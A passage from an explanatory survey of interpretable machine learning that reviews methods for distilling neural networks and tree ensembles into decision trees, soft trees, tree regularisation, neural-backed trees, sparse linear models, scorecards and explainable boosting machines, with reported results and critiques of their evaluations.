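Bastani and colleagues also compared their trees with born-again trees, rule lists (ordered chains of if-then rules) and decision sets (rules without an order). Their trees had higher fidelity than born-again trees at every size they tried, on a diabetes problem and a cart-pole problem, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. A 31-node tree clearly beat the rule lists on both problems and the decision set on cart-pole. The program for decision sets could not handle the diabetes data, which have 384 features.

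The decision tree's advantage over the rule programs on cart-pole may come partly from the inputs. The rule programs required yes-or-no features, so Bastani and colleagues converted the four numerical features into 28 yes-or-no ones, which they think made overfitting more likely. High fidelity to the diabetes model has limited value for prediction, because that model had an F1 score of only 0.24 on the true labels.

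A user study tested readability with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. They answered questions more accurately with the 31-node diabetes tree than with a much shorter rule list. On one question about the rule list, 65% correctly saw that only the first three rules mattered for patients on arthritis medication, while 91% answered the corresponding question about the tree correctly. On cart-pole, the difference between a 15-node tree and a decision set was not statistically significant. The students knew far more about such models than most doctors or loan officers, so the results may not apply to other users.

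### Turning an ensemble into one tree

When the complex model is an ensemble of trees, a program can use the tests in its trees as well as its outputs. *GENESIM* (Vandewiele, Janssens and colleagues, 2016) does this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate trees. It starts with trees from four standard algorithms, including CART and C4.5. To merge two trees, it overlays the regions into which they divide the inputs and builds a new tree that separates the combined regions. It also makes random changes, such as moving a threshold. It keeps the trees with the highest accuracy on a validation set, choosing the smaller tree when accuracy is tied.

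This procedure rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the ensemble, so GENESIM produces a replacement for the ensemble, not strictly a copy of it. The table shows the published results averaged over 12 data sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (ensemble) | 86.0% | many trees |
| Random forest (ensemble) | 85.3% | many trees |
| C4.5 | 82.8% | 36 |
| GENESIM | 82.6% | 38 |
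| CART | 82.0% | 66 |

GENESIM did no better than C4.5, a much simpler method, and scored 3.4 points lower than XGBoost. Its trees were smaller than C4.5's on nine of the data sets but much larger on two others. Vandewiele and colleagues point out that, unlike the other methods, GENESIM was too slow for them to tune its settings, and that it set aside half of its training data for validation.

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) looks for the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble for every possible input. This is a stricter goal than Breiman and Shang's, which *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) describes as finding the tree that best represents the original model under a given distribution of inputs.

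An ensemble of trees can be copied exactly because its finite set of thresholds divides the inputs into boxes, and its prediction is constant within each box. Vidal and colleagues use dynamic programming, as in the search for optimal trees, but on groups of boxes instead of groups of patients. A group whose boxes all have the same prediction becomes a leaf. For any other group, the program looks for the question that leads to the shallowest tree. Finding the shallowest exact copy is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere.

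An exact copy can be far larger than the ensemble, because a single tree has to spell out case by case what the ensemble decides by vote. If three trees each split once, on different features, and the majority decides, the exact copy needs six leaves. With five such trees it needs 20, and with 11 it needs 924, although the 11 trees have only 22 leaves in total.

Vidal and colleagues measured this on six data sets, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each.

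| Model | Average leaves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 51.2 | 80.4% |
| Exact copy with the lowest depth | 567.0 | 80.4% |
| Exact copy with the fewest leaves | 227.1 | 80.4% |
| Lowest-depth copy after pruning | 32.8 | 80.3% |

Much of an exact copy describes inputs that don't appear in the data, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every question that had no training cases down one of its branches. On the breast-cancer data, this cut the tree from 2,279 leaves to 36 and lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 94.6%. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, but it may differ on new ones.

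Even after pruning, the average tree has 33 leaves, and the one for a diabetes data set has 79. The forests were also small, whereas practical ones often have hundreds of deeper trees. The running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still matches the forest exactly, but its trees are about 20% larger. The main results don't include a tree of the same size fitted to the original data, so they don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the forest.

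More recently, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, replace the single tree with a compact set of rules, which they select from an ensemble by solving an optimisation problem. They report better results than existing programs for extracting rules. They also prove that, with enough data, their model predicts about as well as the best weighted combination of the ensemble's rules under the same size limit. A reader of such a model has to add up all the rules that apply to a case instead of following one path through a tree.

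### Copies of clinical networks

In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) copied neural networks that predicted outcomes for 398 patients with respiratory failure at a children's hospital. The inputs were 109 numbers from admission and the first four days on a ventilator. One task was to predict which patients would die within 60 days; 80 did.

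The student models learned to predict the teacher model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. Most were gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the combined errors of the earlier trees. The table reports AUC, the probability that a patient who died gets a higher score than one who survived, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Trained on | Teacher itself | Boosted trees | Single tree |
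|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | – | 0.723 | 0.597 |
| Scores of a feedforward network | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.668 |
| Scores of an autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| Scores of an LSTM (a network for sequences) | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.712 |

Both kinds of student did better when they learned from a teacher than from the true outcomes, and the single tree gained 7 to 12 points. However, Che and colleagues grew their decision trees without pruning until every leaf was pure. Trained on the original labels, such a tree can output only 0 or 1, so it can't rank patients who get the same output. A pruned tree would have been a fairer baseline. The standard deviations across test runs, between 0.06 and 0.09, were also larger than any gap between a teacher and its boosted-tree copy.

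The benefit of copying can disappear when the teacher model is weak. On a second task, about how long patients would need a ventilator, the autoencoder had an AUC of 0.721 and its boosted-tree copy had 0.719, while boosted trees trained on the original labels reached 0.763.

Che and colleagues call their boosted-tree students interpretable, but each student has up to 100 trees, with up to eight leaves per tree. A doctor working out one prediction by hand would have to answer as many as 300 questions and add up 100 numbers. Such a model is not readable by Lipton's standard of simulatability. Che and colleagues concede that it can be harder to interpret than a single tree, but they found the accuracy of single trees unsatisfactory.

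Researchers interpret the student by showing its most important tree and listing the features with the highest importance scores. In the copy of the LSTM, the top four features account for only about a fifth of the total importance, so a short list leaves out most of what the model uses. *Demystifying the Black Box*, a review of predictive models in neurocritical care, lists partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature, as another technique used with these students. Like the importance scores, these plots are post-hoc summaries, and doctors could get similar ones from the original network.

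The single-tree copies may not be readable either. A network gives almost every patient a different score, so a tree grown until its leaves are pure would need nearly one leaf for each of the roughly 318 patients in a training set.

### Why plain imitation fails for control

A policy is a model that chooses actions, such as which way to move the paddle in the video game Pong. A straightforward way to copy a policy is to record the original, called the teacher, as it plays and fit a tree to its choices. Each action affects which situation comes next, so one mistake can put the tree in a situation the teacher never reached. The tree has no training data there and is likely to make another mistake.

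*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound on this damage. If the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the teacher encounters, its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% over 200 steps, the copy makes about two mistakes, and each could spoil up to 200 steps, so the bound is 400. If the loss per step is at most 1, the total can't exceed 200 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing.

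Fidelity also counts every disagreement equally, although some matter much more than others. In the cart-pole results of *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, the tree fitted with sampling agreed with the teacher 86.8% of the time and earned a reward of 190.0 out of 200. The CART tree agreed almost as often, 83.8% of the time, but earned only 35.6.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an extreme example in which the student that agrees less with its teacher wins more. A player moves along a row of squares. It wins the full prize by going left and then stepping down at one particular square, or a slightly smaller prize by reaching the right end. A student that always goes left differs from the teacher only at the square where it should step down, but it wins nothing, while a student that always goes right disagrees with the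 teacher almost everywhere and wins nearly the full prize.

### How VIPER weights situations

Their algorithm, VIPER, deals with both problems. It builds on an earlier method called DAgger, which lets the student play and asks the teacher what it would have done in the situations the student reached. VIPER adds weights based on the teacher's Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If $V(s)$ is the reward the teacher expects from its own choice, the weight is

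$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the loss from choosing the worst possible action. When the ball in Pong is far away, the three actions might have values of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, which gives a weight of 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the best action might be worth 0.90 and the worst −1.00, for a weight of 1.90. VIPER then samples the second situation 95 times as often as the first.

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

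1. It runs the current policy, which is the teacher in the first round and the latest tree after that, and records the situations reached.
2. It labels each situation with the teacher's action and adds it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a new training set according to the weights and fits a tree with CART.

At the end, it returns the tree that performed best in testing. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting at once.

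Bastani and colleagues gave the Pong tree the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of the raw picture. The table shows the smallest trees that reached a given score, where 21 is perfect.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's tree became six times as large when its score rose from 20 points to 21. The size also depends heavily on the task. A tree with one question got a perfect score in a version of cart-pole, while a tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned 4% less reward than the network.

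Li and colleagues argue that VIPER's weights separate the teacher's action from all others but don't distinguish a harmless alternative from a disastrous one. Their method scores every action by how much reward it would lose. They also object that VIPER adds situations the teacher might never encounter, which can change the tree's structure and make it a less accurate copy of the teacher.

Plain imitation can still work on simple tasks. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) used it to copy a network that drives a car out of a valley, a task with only two input numbers. With 167,085 training examples, trees of depth seven or more matched or slightly exceeded the network's reward. The depth-seven tree had 330 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,419 in the network.

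### What a tree policy lets people prove

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. In a toy version of Pong, a 31-node tree earned a perfect score in all its test games. They then wrote the tree and the rules of the game as one set of linear conditions and had a solver search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. The solver found one near the edge of the screen. When the ball started there, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

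Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top that selects a safer action in this situation. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, given the game's simplified physics and a minimum vertical speed for the ball. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others.

They also calculated how far the inputs could change before the Pong player chose a different action. For the 769-node tree, this took under three seconds for each of five situations. For a neural network, a specialised program took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Proofs were harder for cart-pole. They covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics.

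A tree that a computer can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER's deep trees and, like Lipton, judges interpretability by simulatability. The perfect Pong tree has 384 questions, although a single decision uses only those on one path. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. One likely reason is that VIPER fits each tree with CART, so its copies have the weaknesses of greedy trees.

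## Can a network and a tree be trained to fit each other?

The copying methods above fit a tree to a network's outputs without changing the network. How well the tree fits depends on whether the network happens to behave like a tree, and nothing in its training encourages that. Researchers have tried to improve the fit by making trees flexible enough to train like networks, and by penalising networks that only a large tree can copy. Others put a tree on top of the features a network has learned.

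### Soft decision trees

An ordinary tree sends each case down one branch. In the soft decision tree of Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, each node instead gives both branches a probability. The probability of going right at node $i$ is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from logistic regression, $w_i$ has one weight for every feature, $b_i$ is a constant, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decision sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class.

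The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the root sends a case right with probability 0.9 and the next node sends it right with probability 0.8, the rightmost leaf gets $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Its neighbour gets 0.18, and the leaves on the left share the remaining 0.10. Frosst and Hinton use the answer of the most probable leaf. Averaging all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but every node then affects the answer, so explaining it in a tree of depth eight means examining 255 nodes instead of eight.

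These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train all the nodes and leaves together instead of choosing one greedy question at a time. The loss for one case is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q_k^{\ell}.$$

$P^{\ell}(x)$ is the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$, $Q_k^{\ell}$ is that leaf's probability for class $k$, and $T_k$ is the target. (The paper's formula has another logarithm in front of the sum, which would apply to a negative number, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.) Suppose the image shows an 8. The leaf reached with probability 0.72 gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and adds about 0.08 to the loss. The leaf reached with probability 0.18 gives "8" a probability of 0.1 and adds about 0.41. Training can reduce the second amount by sending such images away from that leaf or by raising the leaf's probability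 for "8".

A node can get stuck early in training if it sends almost everything the same way, because the S-shaped function is nearly flat there and the gradient is close to zero. Frosst and Hinton therefore add the penalty

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big[0.5 \log \alpha_i + 0.5 \log(1 - \alpha_i)\big],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the average share of cases that node $i$ sends right. A node with an even split adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that sends 99% of cases right adds 2.31. They halve the penalty at each level down the tree, since a low node may have to separate two classes of very different sizes.

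The tree can learn from the true labels or from a mixture of the labels and a trained network's probabilities. The table shows test accuracy for recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), predicting the outcome of Connect Four games from board positions, and recognising capital letters from numerical measurements.

| Data set | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with the network's outputs | Network |
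|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

The network's outputs helped on all three. On MNIST they closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network, although the tree still made four times as many errors. On the letters they closed only a sixth of the gap.

### Can a reader understand a node that weighs every pixel?

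Frosst and Hinton argue that a reader can understand a prediction by looking at the weights along its path. For images, they display each node's weights as a picture. One node that separates 3s from 8s responds to ink in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the root separates games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

These pictures give a rough idea of what a node does, but nobody could use them to calculate the node's answer. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a path of eight nodes takes 6,272 multiplications. Nodes trained on tabular data have no such pictures, and each one is a logistic regression over every column. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compared a soft tree with a network of similar size. The tree reached 90.35% accuracy and the network 97.80%,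 and the paper describes both as offering little or no interpretability.

*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) tries to make the nodes simpler by adding a penalty that falls as a few features take up more of a node's total weight. To measure the result, Yang divides the absolute value of each weight by the node's total to get shares $\rho_j$, then calculates the effective number of features, $1/\sum_j \rho_j^2$. This number is 4 when four features have equal shares and about 1.9 when their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

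On a data set of 178 wines with 13 measurements each, the penalty reduced the number of effective features from 8.94 to 1.54, and accuracy fell from 100.0% to 93.9%. The test set has only 36 wines, so the drop is about two more misclassified wines per run. On 64-pixel images of digits, the number of effective features fell from 45.28 to 9.06, while accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. A lasso penalty left 5.23 effective features on the wine data, though Yang reports results for only one strength of this penalty.

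The wine tree is much easier to read than the digit tree because its seven nodes mostly depend on one or two named measurements each. The digit tree uses pixels, and a single pixel means little. Yang's model also combines all the leaves, so all 63 nodes of the digit tree affect every prediction. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) addresses this with a penalty that concentrates each prediction on a few leaves.

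Training every node at once is also unstable, because a change near the root alters which cases the lower nodes receive. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) instead adds nodes one at a time, where they are needed. With enough nodes, these trees came closer to the teacher's rewards than full soft trees of the same size did.

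### Penalising a network that needs a large tree

Tree regularisation keeps the network but changes its training. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, point out that networks with very different weights can be about equally accurate, so training might be able to find one that a small tree can copy. They add a penalty to the ordinary loss and calculate it in two steps:

1. They fit a decision tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions on the training inputs and prune it.
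2. They count how many questions the tree asks for each input and take the average.

Suppose a tree with four leaves classifies 60 of 100 patients after one question, 30 after two and ten after three. Its average path length is 1.5, while a balanced tree with four leaves always has an average of 2. Wu and colleagues prefer average path length to the number of nodes, which would penalise a tree for detailed rules that apply to a few unusual patients. Average path length also favours the long, thin trees that participants in Zhou and colleagues' study found easier to interpret.

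Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly, because the penalty has no gradient that shows which way to move the network's weights. If a small change in the weights moves a patient's predicted risk from 0.43 to 0.44, the prediction is still "no", so the tree and its average path length stay the same and the gradient is zero. When a patient's risk crosses 0.5, the tree may suddenly change, and the average path length might jump from 3.2 to 3.6. The gradient is undefined at such a jump.

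Wu and colleagues get around this with a second, small network that takes all the weights of the main network as its input and estimates the average path length. Its estimate changes smoothly, so it provides a gradient. They train it by minimising

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j)\big)^2$$

plus a small penalty on its own weights. Here $W_j$ is one complete set of weights for the main network, $\Omega(W_j)$ is the true average path length, and $\hat{\Omega}(W_j)$ is the estimate.

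Each training step provides only one example of $W_j$, which may contain thousands of numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore add random sets of weights and sets from other training runs. They also discard old examples as training proceeds, because the main network no longer resembles them. With these measures, the method works for networks with hundreds of units. On speech recordings, a pass through the data took 3,977 seconds when it included retraining the estimator, compared with 2,116 for ordinary training. They retrained the estimator only once every 25 passes, so a pass took 2,191 seconds on average.

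### What tree regularisation achieved on clinical data

The main experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of network for sequences. One data set has hourly records of 35 vital signs and laboratory results for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Another has records of 53,236 patients with HIV, from visits several months apart. Wu and colleagues compared their penalty with the lasso and with a penalty on squared weights, at many strengths. They fitted a tree to each network and measured the tree's average path length. The table shows how much higher the tree-regularised networks' AUC was at similar path lengths.

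| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV, low count of CD4 blood cells | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, trouble taking medication as prescribed | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Recognising consonants such as "b" and "g" in speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

The networks usually also had a higher AUC than decision trees of similar path length fitted directly to the data. These comparisons use the network's AUC but the path length of the tree that copies it. The tree agreed with the network on 81% of test cases for deaths in hospital and on 93% for the best three of the 12 tasks. Training made the tree a better explanation of the network, but it is still a post-hoc one, and the gains in the table may not carry over to the tree itself.

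Wu and colleagues consider paths of up to 25 questions short enough to follow by hand, which is optimistic given how many mistakes Slack and colleagues' participants made on much smaller trees. The only evidence from users is comments by clinicians. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation used four measures of breathing. The tree for hospital deaths rated some young patients without organ failure as high risk and some with organ failure as low risk, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. This is a useful way to find faults, but it doesn't show that the specialist could predict the network's answers.

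A network can also be used just to correct the errors of a simpler model. Wu and colleagues did this with a GRU and a hidden Markov model, which assigns each hour to one of a few states that people can inspect. For mechanical ventilation, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, compared with 60 for the GRU alone. The path length covers only the GRU's part, so a reader still has to understand the states.

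For some problems, no single small tree may be able to copy an accurate network. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, 2019) therefore let experts divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and non-surgical intensive-care units. They then penalise the size of a separate tree for each region. This suits doctors who already treat these groups differently, but it needs a sensible division in advance.

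### A tree in place of the final layer

Trees fitted to raw pixels do poorly on photographs. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) replace only the last layer of an image network with a tree. They call the result a neural-backed decision tree.

The final layer of an ordinary network has one list of weights for each class. Wan and colleagues group the classes with the most similar lists, then group those groups, until a single root remains. Each class becomes a leaf that keeps its own weights, and each group gets the average of its members' weights. Each node multiplies the image's features by each child's weights, adds up the results for that child and converts the totals into a probability for each child. As in a soft decision tree, the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root to its leaf.

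The most probable class may be under the less likely branch. Suppose the root gives "vehicle" 0.55 and "animal" 0.45, the vehicle node gives "car" 0.60, and the animal node gives "cat" 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.33 for car and 0.43 for cat, so the model predicts "cat". The model can therefore recover from an uncertain decision near the root, but someone who followed the likelier branch at each node would arrive at "car".

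The ordinary loss trains the network to separate classes, not groups of classes. Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further with an additional loss on the tree's class probabilities. Without this additional loss, accuracy on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet was only 45.51%. The table gives results with ResNet18, including results for an ordinary decision tree fitted to the same learned features.

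| Data set | Ordinary network | Neural-backed tree | Decision tree on the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.97% | 94.82% | 93.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.92% | 77.09% | 64.45% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 64.13% | 64.23% | 52.09% |

On ImageNet, a version based on the network EfficientNet reached 76.60% accuracy, compared with 77.23% for the original. The gap is small partly because of the extra loss, which also improves the network when it runs with its ordinary final layer. ResNet18 trained with the extra loss and run with its ordinary final layer scored 66.55% on TinyImageNet, 2.3 points higher than with the tree. On CIFAR-100 it scored 76.96%, and the tree was no less accurate.

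### What the path explains

The path shows the order in which the model narrows down the classes, for example from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat". Each node is named with the most specific noun in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, that covers all the classes below it. But the network groups classes by how they look, and may put birds with planes because both appear against the sky. WordNet has no noun for such groups or for properties such as "cylindrical".

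Wan and colleagues tested the nodes' names on images of kinds of objects that the network had not seen in training. The node that separates animals from vehicles sent 74.79% of these images the right way, while the ordinary network chose a class from the right group for 66.08%. So "animal" describes the node better than it describes anything in the original network, but the node was still wrong for about a quarter of the images.

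The user surveys are less favourable to the tree than Wan and colleagues suggest. In one, people saw explanations for three predictions and had to pick out the wrong prediction. They succeeded in 237 of 600 cases with the tree's decisions and in 87 with heatmaps of important pixels. Guessing would succeed in about 200, so the heatmaps misled people and the tree helped only slightly. One reason the tree didn't help more is that the survey hid its last decision, where about 37% of its errors occur.

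In another survey, people classified heavily blurred images, helped by two models that disagreed. They sided with the neural-backed tree in 312 of 600 cases and with the ordinary network, explained by a heatmap, in 167. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust, but each model was right for 30% of the images, so the tree's accuracy did not justify the extra trust. When people chose directly between the two kinds of explanation, 65.9% preferred the tree overall and 73.5% when the prediction was wrong.

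The decision inside each node remains hidden, because "animal" is a weighted sum of hundreds of unnamed features. *Vehicle Behavior Prediction by Episodic-Memory Implanted NDT* (2024) describes the path as explainable but the single decisions on it as not. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, raise a similar objection to a forest built on a network's features. ProtoTree compares the image with a learned prototype at each node, which gives every decision a picture, but the objections to ProtoPNet's matches apply here too.

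For data that mix tables and images, the hidden part can be smaller. *Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (2025) introduces trees that can use table columns as well as neural networks that process images. The trees outperformed plain networks on such data, but those networks were a weak baseline because they learned almost nothing.

### Trees over part filters

Features are easier to name if the network was trained with the filter loss, which ties each filter roughly to one object part. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) use such a network. They label each filter with a part, by hand or from marked positions, and then describe how the later layers combine the parts.

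For any one image, those layers amount to a weighted sum of the filters' responses, but the weights differ between images. If a head filter responds with 3 and has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to the score for "bird". A standing bird may get most of its score from the head and a flying one from the wings. Zhang and colleagues organise these cases into a tree for each category:

1. Every training image of the category starts as a leaf with its own weights.
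2. The program merges two nodes into a new one, with weights that suit both groups of images and use only the important filters.
3. It repeats this as long as the gain from having fewer nodes below the root outweighs any loss in separating the category from other images.

The tree's nodes contain weighted sums instead of questions. To find the right node for a new image, the program needs that image's weights. It gets these from the network, so the tree explains the network but can't replace it.

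The table shows results for VGG-16 networks on 30 kinds of animal. The overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the filters' contributions according to the tree match their contributions in the network. The networks were 96.7% accurate.

| Level of the tree | Average number of nodes | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% |
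| Leaves | one per training image | 1.00 | 87.8% |

The second level, with about five nodes, is short enough to read and loses only 2.3 points of accuracy, but it poorly describes which filters the network used. The lower levels are more faithful but far too large to read. Their accuracy is lower because the method finds what images of one category have in common and doesn't use any other images.

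Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation because the filters match parts only roughly and each node leaves out minor filters. Adding up the contributions by part hides some of these errors. On bird photographs, the second level's estimates for four parts were off by an average of 1.3% of the network's score. A reader can therefore learn roughly how much the head mattered, but not whether the network responded to its shape, its colour or the beak.

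## What do linear and additive models offer, trained directly or as copies?

Linear and additive models add up a separate contribution from each feature, so a reader can look up what a feature does in one place, unlike in a tree.

### How the lasso removes features

For $n$ training cases, the lasso chooses the intercept $b$ and the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

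The first term is the squared error on the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the price of a unit of weight.

An example with one feature shows why many weights become exactly zero. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and its weight would be $a$ without the penalty. Training then minimises $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2 + \lambda|w|$, apart from a constant. Moving the weight towards zero reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit, however small the weight already is. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, the best weight is 1.5. With $a = 0.3$, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the loss in fit all the way to zero, so the best weight is 0. A penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ would give 1.33 and 0.2 instead. This penalty falls by less per unit as the weight shrinks, so it never removes a feature completely.

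The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, as the change from 2 to 1.5 shows. The features need to be on a common scale, because a change of units that makes a weight smaller also reduces its penalty.

### Monotonic models and scorecards

Some constraints fix the direction of an effect, as when a lender requires that a missed payment never improves an applicant's score. A linear model can meet such a constraint by fixing the sign of a weight. If a model has a separate value for each range of a feature, training can average neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. For example, if four equally common age groups get risk contributions of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and risk must not fall with age, the middle two both become 0.45. The constraint removes dips caused by noise, but it does harm if the true effect changes direction, as with body temperature, where both extremes are dangerous.

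A scoring system is a linear model whose weights are all small whole numbers. Rudin and colleagues note that medicine and criminal justice use such systems because people can memorise them. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) proposed one for estimating whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| A suspicious object is the primary reason for the stop | 3 |
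| Sight or sound of criminal activity is a secondary reason | 1 |
| There is a bulge in the person's clothing | 1 |

A person with a bulge who was stopped near sounds of criminal activity scores 2, while a suspicious object alone scores 3. Anyone can do this sum and see that the object counts for more than the other two circumstances together. The total only ranks people, so a user still needs past data to find out how often people with each score had a weapon.

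The simplest way to get whole-number weights is to fit a logistic regression, rescale its weights and round them. Weights of 2.4, 0.9 and 0.7, divided by 0.8, round to 3, 1 and 1. But ten further features with weights of 0.3 would all round to zero, although together they could add almost four points to a score. Searching directly for the best whole numbers avoids this but is a hard optimisation problem, which Rudin and colleagues include among their ten challenges for the field.

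### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

In a linear model, every extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. An additive model replaces each weight with a function:

$$h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $h_0$ is the intercept, and $h_i$ can be any curve, such as one that is flat until age 50 and steep after 80. The optional last term covers pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. To predict a probability, the model passes the total through the S-shaped logistic function. A reader sees one graph for each feature and a grid of values for each pair.

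*InterpretML* (2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine, a program that learns these curves from small trees. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the training:

1. The program divides each numerical feature into bins, such as ages 60 to 62. It keeps these bins throughout training.
2. It grows a shallow tree that may use only the first feature, multiplies the tree's predictions by a small learning rate, and stores them as the start of that feature's curve.
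3. It works out what the model still gets wrong and fits the next tree to these errors, using only the second feature.
4. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it repeats the cycle many times.

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains that for losses other than squared error, the trees fit the negative gradient of the loss. Each tree uses a single feature, so all the trees for age, for example, add up to one curve. The boosted trees that Che and colleagues used as students differ mainly in that they mix features, so they can't be merged into one graph per feature.

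Because the learning rate is small, the order of the features hardly matters. Suppose two columns hold the same measurement. With a learning rate of 1, the first column would take the whole effect. With a rate of 0.1, the first takes 10%, the second takes 10% of the remaining 90%, and so on, until the first has about 53% and the second 47%. With a rate of 0.01, the split is almost exactly even.

Explainable boosting machines make predictions using only lookups and additions. In Billa and colleagues' benchmark, they were among the strongest interpretable methods for predicting numerical values.

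### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for visible curves comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They trained an additive model with pairwise interactions to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In the model, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have withheld this care from patients who needed it.

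In the 1990s, researchers working on the same problem found that neural networks were the most accurate models. They decided against using them on patients because a set of rules learned from the same data contained the asthma effect, and nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, asks whether a model trained on a million patients is safe to use if its test AUC is 0.95. The pneumonia case shows that a high test AUC doesn't establish safety. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so the misleading asthma effect made the model's test predictions more accurate.

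In an additive model, doctors can correct the asthma term by hand. Deleting the asthma column before training would be worse, because correlated features, such as wheezing, could take over part of the effect. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) makes the same argument about race in credit scoring. Removing the column spreads the bias over income, education and other correlated features, where it is harder to find and correct. Visible curves help only if somebody recognises the mistake. Doctors know about asthma, but they might find a false effect of an obscure blood test plausible.

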